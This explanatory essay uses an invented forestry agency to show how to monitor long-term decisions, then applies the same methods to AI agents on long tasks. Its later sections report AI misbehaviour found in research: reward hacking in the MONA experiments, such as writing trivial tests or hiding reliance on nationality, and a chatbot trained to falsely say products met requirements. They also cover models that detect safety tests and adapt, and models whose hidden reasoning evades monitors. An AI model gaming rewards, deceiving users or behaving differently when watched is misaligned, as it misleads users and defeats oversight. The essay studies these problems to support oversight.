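Fewer false alarms mean slower detection. If bad years really do come one year in five, this alarm takes about 25 years on average to go off. The agency can reduce the delay by adding a lower trigger with a cheaper response. At a score of 5, which has at most a 1 in 5 chance of being a false alarm, foresters could inspect the damaged stands. At 20, they would stop the thinnings that seem to be responsible. Similarly, when the Delta Programme's experts warned that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed, the programme paid for more research and left the plan unchanged for the time being.

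### Recalibrating the simulator

The agency can also use new measurements to correct its simulator. *Evaluating Local Calibration Methods for Improving Diameter Growth Predictions* (2025) compared four ways of doing this for 11 tree species in Virginia, using 1,090 plots that field crews had measured twice. The growth model was based on the southern version of the Forest Vegetation Simulator, the model that overpredicted growth in California.

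One method corrects every local prediction by the median local error. The random intercept also adds a local correction, but estimates it with a statistical model that typically pulls it towards zero where there are few data. The other two methods fit a straight line between predicted and measured growth. One of them forces the line through zero, so it multiplies every prediction by the same factor.

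The researchers tested each method on trees they had left out of the calibration. Over five to seven years, the equivalence tests could rule out errors in trunk diameter above 0.11 centimetres for the median method and the fitted lines, and above 0.03 for two regression-based methods. For the random intercept, they could rule out only errors above 0.2. All four improved on the uncalibrated model. But the trees left out had grown in similar conditions to the others, so the test shows little about growth in a hotter decade. Even an error of 0.11 centimetres could add up to about 0.9 over fifty years if it were always in the same direction.

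Two ways of correcting a simulator's forecasts can give similar results on past records but different results for a new policy. Suppose a simulator predicts that two trunks will thicken by 1 and 2 centimetres, and they actually thicken by 0.8 and 1.6. Subtracting the median error of 0.3 gives 0.7 and 1.7, while multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.8 and 1.6. If the simulator then predicts 4 centimetres for a tree in a heavily thinned stand, subtracting gives 3.7 and multiplying gives 3.2. If it predicts 0.5 centimetres more growth under the new policy than under the alternative, subtracting the same amount from both forecasts leaves that predicted gain unchanged, but multiplying both by 0.8 reduces it to 0.4.

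The agency has to test a recalibrated simulator as a new one, on records that nobody used for the recalibration. It must also repeat the policy's stress test, because the policy may have exploited errors that the recalibration removed. If the contractor also retrains the policy, the result is a new candidate and needs its own approval.

Recalibration can also hide a failure. Suppose the contractor forecast growth of 4.5 for the first decade and 5.4 for the second. The trees grow by 4.0 in the first decade, so the contractor lowers the second forecast to 4.9. If growth is then 4.9, the staff can report that the policy is exactly on target, even though growth is still below the 5.0 under current practice, which the policy should have overtaken by then. The agency should therefore compare growth with the original forecast as well as the latest one.

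### AI models that change before the results arrive

If the contractor releases a new version every two years, the agency will have used 25 versions by 2076. The five decisions in one stand will probably come from five different versions, so no version will have a fifty-year record of its own.

Over time, the agency can evaluate the procedure that produces and approves the versions. Each version should forecast growth after five, ten and fifty years. If eight of the first ten five-year forecasts turn out too high, the agency has reason to adjust the eleventh downward, whichever model produced it. If the forecasts were independent, an unbiased procedure would produce eight or more high forecasts out of ten about 5 per cent of the time. But forecasts for overlapping years are affected by the same weather, so the evidence of bias is weaker than that figure suggests.

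The agency can also test the procedure on past data. An analyst gives the contractor only the records up to 1995, has it train a policy, and puts that policy through the full approval process. The analyst then compares the forecasts with growth up to 2025. As in a hindcast, a good result is less informative than a bad one because the developers already know something about what happened after the cutoff. Another test is to submit a few policies with known faults, such as one that ignores wind damage, and count how many the reviewers approve.

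None of this proves that the procedure will choose good fifty-year policies. Haasnoot and colleagues cite a warning from 1993 that short-term results can't prove that a planning method works. Following one plan for many years can't prove it either, unless a competing plan runs beside it. The holdout is such a plan, but it will only show how the whole succession of versions performed, not which versions were good.

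Small updates need a rule too. Before each release, the analyst can run the new version on all 3,000 stands and count the decisions that differ from the version the agency approved. Comparing it only with the previous version would miss gradual change, because ten updates that each alter 2 per cent of decisions could together alter up to 20 per cent.

### Keeping records that someone can score in 2076

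Someone in 2076 can judge the version used in 2031 only if the agency has kept what that version received and predicted. For every decision, the agency should store:

- the data on the stand exactly as the software received them, even if someone later corrects a mistake
- the versions of the policy and the simulator, with their settings and calibration data
- the recommended action, and the probability of each action if the choice involved chance
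- what the foresters actually did and, if they overruled the policy, why
- the growth forecast for each later measurement, with a range and the assumed weather

The ranges can show whether a version was overconfident. If it gave 90 per cent ranges for 100 stands and only 60 of those ranges contained the measured growth, its later forecasts should have wider ranges, unless one storm caused most of the misses.

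Storing the software may not be enough, because a program from 2031 might not run in 2060, and a contractor that hosts the model on its own computers may withdraw it or go out of business. The agency should also save each version's recommendations and forecasts for all 3,000 stands as plain tables, with copies in two places. The contract should give the agency the right to keep these tables.

### A monitoring plan for the invented agency

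The agency's plan might fit on one page:

| Assumption | Measurement | Trigger | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early growth matches the forecast of 4.5 | Growth in the 440 lottery stands, every five years | Below 4.0 at the first measurement | Head of inventory | Freeze the number of stands and rerun the simulator with the actual weather |
| Trees respond to thinning as predicted | Growth of thinned minus unthinned lottery stands | Response below 70 per cent of the forecast | Head of inventory | Suspend the policy's thinnings in that type of stand |
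| Thinning adds few storm and beetle losses | Yearly survey of policy stands and the holdout | Running score of 5, then 20 | Forest protection officer | At 5, inspect the damage; at 20, stop thinning in successive decades and on exposed ridges |
| Losses stay within the written claim | Share of stands destroyed in each decade | More than one percentage point above current practice | Director | Record the claim as failed and return to current practice |
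| Machines do no lasting damage to soil | Inspection after every thinning | Any lasting damage | District forester | Stop work on that soil type and correct the map |
| Droughts resemble those in the trials | Weather service records | A fourth severe drought year in a row | Climate analyst | Suspend thinning in the driest stands and repeat the stress test |
| The simulator predicts the effect of thinning to within 0.3 | Equivalence test on new plots, every ten years | Test not passed | Independent analyst | Recalibrate, then test the simulator and policy again |
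| The software still makes the decisions the agency approved | Comparison on all 3,000 stands before each release | More than 2 per cent of decisions differ | Chief forester | Treat the new version as a new candidate |
| Old forecasts remain readable | Yearly attempt to open and score a stored forecast | Any failure | Archivist | Restore the copy before the next release |

Each owner must begin the response within 30 days. The director may overrule a trigger, but only by publishing a reason and a review date. The agency reviews the measurements every five years and the triggers every ten. It may tighten a trigger at any time, but it may not loosen one that has already gone off until someone outside the agency has examined the evidence.

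## Applying these methods to AI agents that work on long tasks

The candidate policy recommends an action for one stand at a time, but organisations now give some AI systems much longer tasks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents as systems that pursue complicated goals on their own with only light human supervision. A long-task agent runs on a language model, a program that learned to write and reason from large amounts of text, and works for hours, days or longer between checks. The invented agency might give such an agent three days to draw up next year's thinning plan. The agent would read the stand records, run the simulator, compare alternatives and write the work orders.

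This agent is hard to supervise because it takes hundreds of actions that nobody watches, and because nobody will know until the 2070s whether its plan was good. Either problem can occur without the other:

| | Results appear soon | Results appear late |
|---|---|---|
| Short task | Adding up last month's timber sales | Advising whether to thin one stand |
| Long task | Rewriting the timber sales software over three days | Drawing up the thinning plan over three days |

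*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires in sequence. By that definition, the thinning policy has a very short horizon of five decisions per stand, although its results take fifty years to appear. Rewriting the sales software has a long horizon, but staff can test the result the same afternoon.

### Judging outcomes and judging steps

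Suppose the planning task takes 200 steps and the agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If a reviewer rejects the finished plan, the rejection doesn't show which steps went wrong. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found this difficulty in both training and testing. A single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers score the individual steps instead. When the outcome is decades away, they may have only the steps to score.

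Scoring individual steps can also mislead. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that every action can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved. A good step can look bad, as when the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that top players thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. A thinning that sets a forest stand back for a decade may look like a mistake too, and nobody can tell for several decades whether it was one.

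### Rewarding a step for the overseer's forecast

Reinforcement learning normally scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of everything that follows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the second part with an overseer's opinion:

ordinary training: score = r + V(s′)

MONA: score = r + A

Here A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the action's results. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent to optimize only one step ahead. Any longer foresight comes from the overseer, who may be a person, a panel or another AI system.

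The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, which is earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. For example, with the invented simulator that left out wind damage, ordinary training rewards a policy for thinning twice in a row because the simulated growth in later decades counts towards both thinnings. MONA leaves that later growth out of the score. A forester who dislikes a second thinning so soon gives it a low A, even if nobody has noticed the fault in the simulator.

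Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its programs could easily pass. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers scored each step the same way with MONA, but the model earned less reward and wrote better programs.

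In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it in the rewritten text. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score.

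The third experiment was a toy problem on a grid, in which an agent could collect its reward twice by blocking a camera. The agent learned to do this when it was trained on rewards many steps ahead, but not when it was trained with MONA. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they are weak evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps.

The benefit disappears if the approval depends on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment, but had a fixed copy of the model complete each application and used the result as the approval term A. Nationality again influenced the decisions. A forest contractor would make the same mistake by replacing the forester's opinion with a simulation that runs to 2076.

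However, a system trained with MONA will rarely find a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise, so AlphaGo's surprising move would have been difficult or impossible to learn. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of the time did not need MONA. For a thinning policy, the larger difficulty is that A has to come from someone who can foresee the effect of a thinning over fifty years. Foresters know a good deal about the first two decades, but for the 2060s they may have little more evidence than the simulator is built on.

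### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

Many chatbots learn from people who rate an answer right after reading it. These raters must guess how the advice will turn out, and the advice itself can make them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses hindsight simulation, in which another model simulates what the user does next and what happens, and the rater sees this before rating the answer.

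The experiments covered advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, a customer with a requirement, such as a certain television resolution, bought one of three products or nothing. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid €500 when the cheapest suitable product cost €400 scored 0.8.

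With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the advice fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. A larger language model stood in for the human raters in training, but Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
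|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the advice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64 per cent | 23 per cent |

The ratings in the first row could not show which chatbot was better. An agency would collect the same kind of rating if it asked foresters how satisfied they were with an agent's advice on thinning.

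Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the user's expectations if the simulator never sees its answer. That is partly right, but a chatbot could still learn to steer users towards products whose results the simulator overestimates, just as a thinning policy can. The risk is small in a shop, where a table of product features determines whether the purchase was suitable. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop through many stages.

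Farquhar and colleagues explicitly disagree with RLHS. They think it is safer to keep outcomes out of the ratings and deal with flattering or false answers by other means. The two experiments don't really contradict each other. In the shop experiment, the weak point was the rater's forecast, and the simulated outcome was easy to get right. In the loan experiment, the outcome rewarded the wrong behaviour. The choice therefore depends on whether the rater or the simulated outcome is easier to exploit, and over fifty years of forest growth both are fairly easy to exploit.

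### Checking forecasts that nobody can score yet

The planning agent will also make forecasts, such as the chance of a beetle outbreak. An analyst can't score a forecast for 2050 today, but can check whether the agent's forecasts are consistent. Suppose the agent gives a 30 per cent chance of an outbreak by 2040 and, when asked separately, a 25 per cent chance of one by 2050. Any outbreak that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2050, so the chance by 2050 must be at least as high as the chance by 2040. At least one of the two forecasts must therefore be wrong by 2.5 percentage points or more.

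Other checks use conditional probabilities. If the agent gives a 40 per cent chance of a long drought, a 50 per cent chance of an outbreak with one and a 10 per cent chance without, then the overall chance of an outbreak has to be

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

An agent contradicts itself if it answers 40 per cent when asked directly but its other forecasts imply a different figure. The analyst can also reword a question and check whether the answer changes. Failing these checks is good evidence that the forecasts are poor, but passing them is only weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because an agent that takes every number from one simulator will be perfectly consistent even if the simulator overpredicts growth by 27 per cent.

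In a backtest, a model forecasts events that have already happened, but a language model may have learned the outcomes in training. Suppose a model would forecast 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly without having seen the answers, but it has learned the answers to 30 of the 100 questions in the test. Its score will be 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72, and a newer model that has learned more of the answers will score higher even if it forecasts no better. Telling the model to ignore everything after 1995 doesn't remove what it has learned.

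Knowledge of later events can leak in through the questions too. An analyst in 2026 who asks whether beetles will destroy half of British Columbia's pine chose that question because they know it happened. An agent that can search the web may also find later information in a page dated 1998 that someone has since edited.

A clean test of a model's forecasts uses only events after its training data end. For a recent model, that allows forecasts of a few months, or perhaps a year or two. A clean test of a twenty-year forecast would need a model trained only on text from before 2006, which would probably be so much weaker that we could learn little about the current model from its results. This also weakens the agency's plan to test the contractor's procedure on records up to 1995. Withholding the later records is enough if the policy learns only from the agency's records, but not if it is built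 on a language model, which may have learned about later events from its training text.

### What twenty edits do to a document

A similar consistency check can show how reliably agents do long tasks. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave language models pairs of editing tasks in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model had to split an organisation's accounts into a file for each type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. A model that makes no mistakes returns the original document, so the researchers could score long tasks without writing a correct answer for every step.

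Researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, with ten consecutive round trips (20 edits). The score compares meaning rather than wording. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, while changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot.

| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 per cent | 86.6 per cent | 80.9 per cent |
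| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 per cent | 79.5 per cent | 73.1 per cent |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 per cent | 79.4 per cent | 71.5 per cent |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 per cent | 73.3 per cent | 64.1 per cent |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 per cent | 62.1 per cent | 48.3 per cent |

After two edits, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 looked equally good. If each round trip had done as much damage as the first, GPT 5 would have finished with 41 per cent and Kimi K2.5 with 39. Both did better than these projections, and Kimi K2.5 finished almost 16 points ahead of GPT 5. An agency that chose between them after a short test would have had no reason to prefer Kimi K2.5.

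Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports a loss of roughly 19 to 34 per cent for strong models over the 20 edits, which matches the results for the five best models in the study. For Python programs, the average loss was under 1 per cent. The note warns against reading too much into the figures, because the test allows almost no human checking between steps and doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted. Giving four of the models basic tools for editing files and running code made their results slightly worse, but commercial systems have more elaborate tools and checks. Developers have since released stronger models, so the percentages are probably out of date, though the warning about short tests will stay relevant for longer.

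### Finding the decisions that matter in a long record

A supervisor can't read every step the planning agent takes, so the agency may use a second AI system to pick out the decisions a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well eight language models do this in software projects. In one test, the researchers changed five behaviours in each program so that it no longer matched its written description but still passed all its tests. In another, they took 100 real sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did, showed the reviewing model only what came before the objection, and asked it to identify the decision the user had objected to.

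The researchers also tried sorting the record first, using a fixed procedure without AI. It groups each action with the request that led to it and the response that followed, and keeps links to the original text. In the real sessions, this raised the score for identifying the decision for seven of the eight models, from an average of 0.42 to 0.47 out of 1. The improvement is useful, but no model scored above 0.52, so a director can't assume that the reviewing system reported every important choice an agent made.

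A limited release at OpenAI revealed unwanted behavior that earlier evaluations had missed. The company had given some of its own staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. After seeing the failures, OpenAI paused access, turned them into new evaluations and trained the model to keep following its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can halt the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones still missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

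Because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to these failures, the replay is like testing a simulator on the data used to calibrate it. The several weeks of use that followed without a serious problem are better evidence, but that is still a short period.

### Test environments, logs, checks and permissions

Most of the methods for slow physical systems have a counterpart for agents, with a test environment replacing the simulator. The invented agency could give the planning agent a copy of its database and a mail system that sends nothing, then review the resulting plan. As with a simulator, passing the test is evidence only about conditions like those tested. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an office vending machine that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run, which lost money in the first month. Results in Anthropic's offices later improved substantially with better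 models and a second agent as manager, but the same system then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*.

Agent logs take the place of past records. Unlike the foresters' records, a log can contain everything the agent received, and often the probability of each choice. Reasons missing from the log can still bias the comparison if staff give the agent only the easy tasks. The number of decisions is a bigger obstacle, because a new agent will almost never repeat 200 logged steps exactly. But if staff can safely repeat the task, they can run the new agent on it instead of estimating its results from old logs.

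For long agent tasks, intermediate checks serve as surrogates for the final result. Passing tests doesn't guarantee that a program is good, since the altered programs in Sun and colleagues' study passed theirs. Tests are even weaker evidence if the developer trained the agent to pass such tests, as when the model in the MONA experiment wrote trivial ones. Chen and colleagues warn that the step-by-step scores used in training and those used in evaluation may rest on the same mistaken idea of progress. The agency should therefore keep some checks that the developer has never seen. It should also compare the results of its checks with the finished work, because an agent that is ahead early can end up behind. For a task that ends in three days, staff can make this comparison dozens of times a year.

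For an AI agent, stage gates become limits on permissions. The planning agent might at first only read records, then draft plans, then issue work orders that a forester approves, and finally issue small orders alone. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain why people must set such limits before the agent acts. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approves every message, she saves no time, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may notice harm too late. They propose that she write down the agent's rules, values and limits in advance, including when it must stop and ask, then inspect the logs afterwards and revise the rules.

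The calculation for a gradual rollout also applies to agents. If an agent changes 40 stand records a day and a typical mistake takes 30 days to notice, it will have made 1,200 changes by then. A limit of 10 a day reduces that to 300. Staff can withdraw a permission in seconds, but they can't undo a thinning the agent ordered once the trees are cut. Such orders therefore require evidence about the forest, not just a good record on correspondence or database work.

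### Reruns and copies

In some ways agents are far easier to test than forests. A forester can't grow the same stand twice, once with thinning and once without, but staff can return an agent to the same starting point and run it again as often as their budget allows. If none of 300 reruns contains a serious error, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such errors on that task is below 1 per cent. They can also change one detail and keep everything else the same, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality.

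Rerunning the planning task 300 times produces 300 plans but no fifty-year outcomes, so reruns help with the length of the task but not with the delay before results appear.

Copies also tend to fail together. Suppose one reviewer misses a certain kind of fault 10 per cent of the time. Two reviewers who err independently both miss it 1 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is

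0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

With a correlation of 0.8, which two copies of the same model might have, this comes to 8.2 per cent, so the second reviewer adds very little. The agency should have a different model or a person review the agent's plan.

### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike a spruce, an agent may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that its newer models can often recognise tests and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. Unrealistic data or inconsistent software responses can reveal the test.

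Suppose an agent makes a certain kind of unauthorised change in 5 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. The agency will measure a rate of

0.2 × 5 per cent = 1 per cent

More tests of the same kind would measure the 1 per cent rate more precisely but would not bring it closer to 5 per cent. More realistic tests would help, and so would comparing the rate in tests with the rate in monitored real work. None of the earlier methods had to deal with a policy that behaves better because it is being evaluated. The thinning policy only exploited errors in its simulator.

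### Reasoning that is harder to read

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies how well this and other monitoring works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers expected.

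One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only do it with problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. The article adds that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were monitored. The more thinking a model can do without writing it down, the less an overseer has to read, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

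This matters for the agency's plans because, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), another AI system typically reads the agent's actions and reasoning. Unlike a tape measure, which will work as well on a trunk in 2076 as it does now, a way of monitoring agents may stop working when the contractor releases its next version. The agency should therefore test the monitoring along with the agent. Before each release, staff can repeat the planted-error test that the agency uses on its human reviewers. If the monitoring catches fewer errors than before, the new version should start with fewer permissions than the old one.
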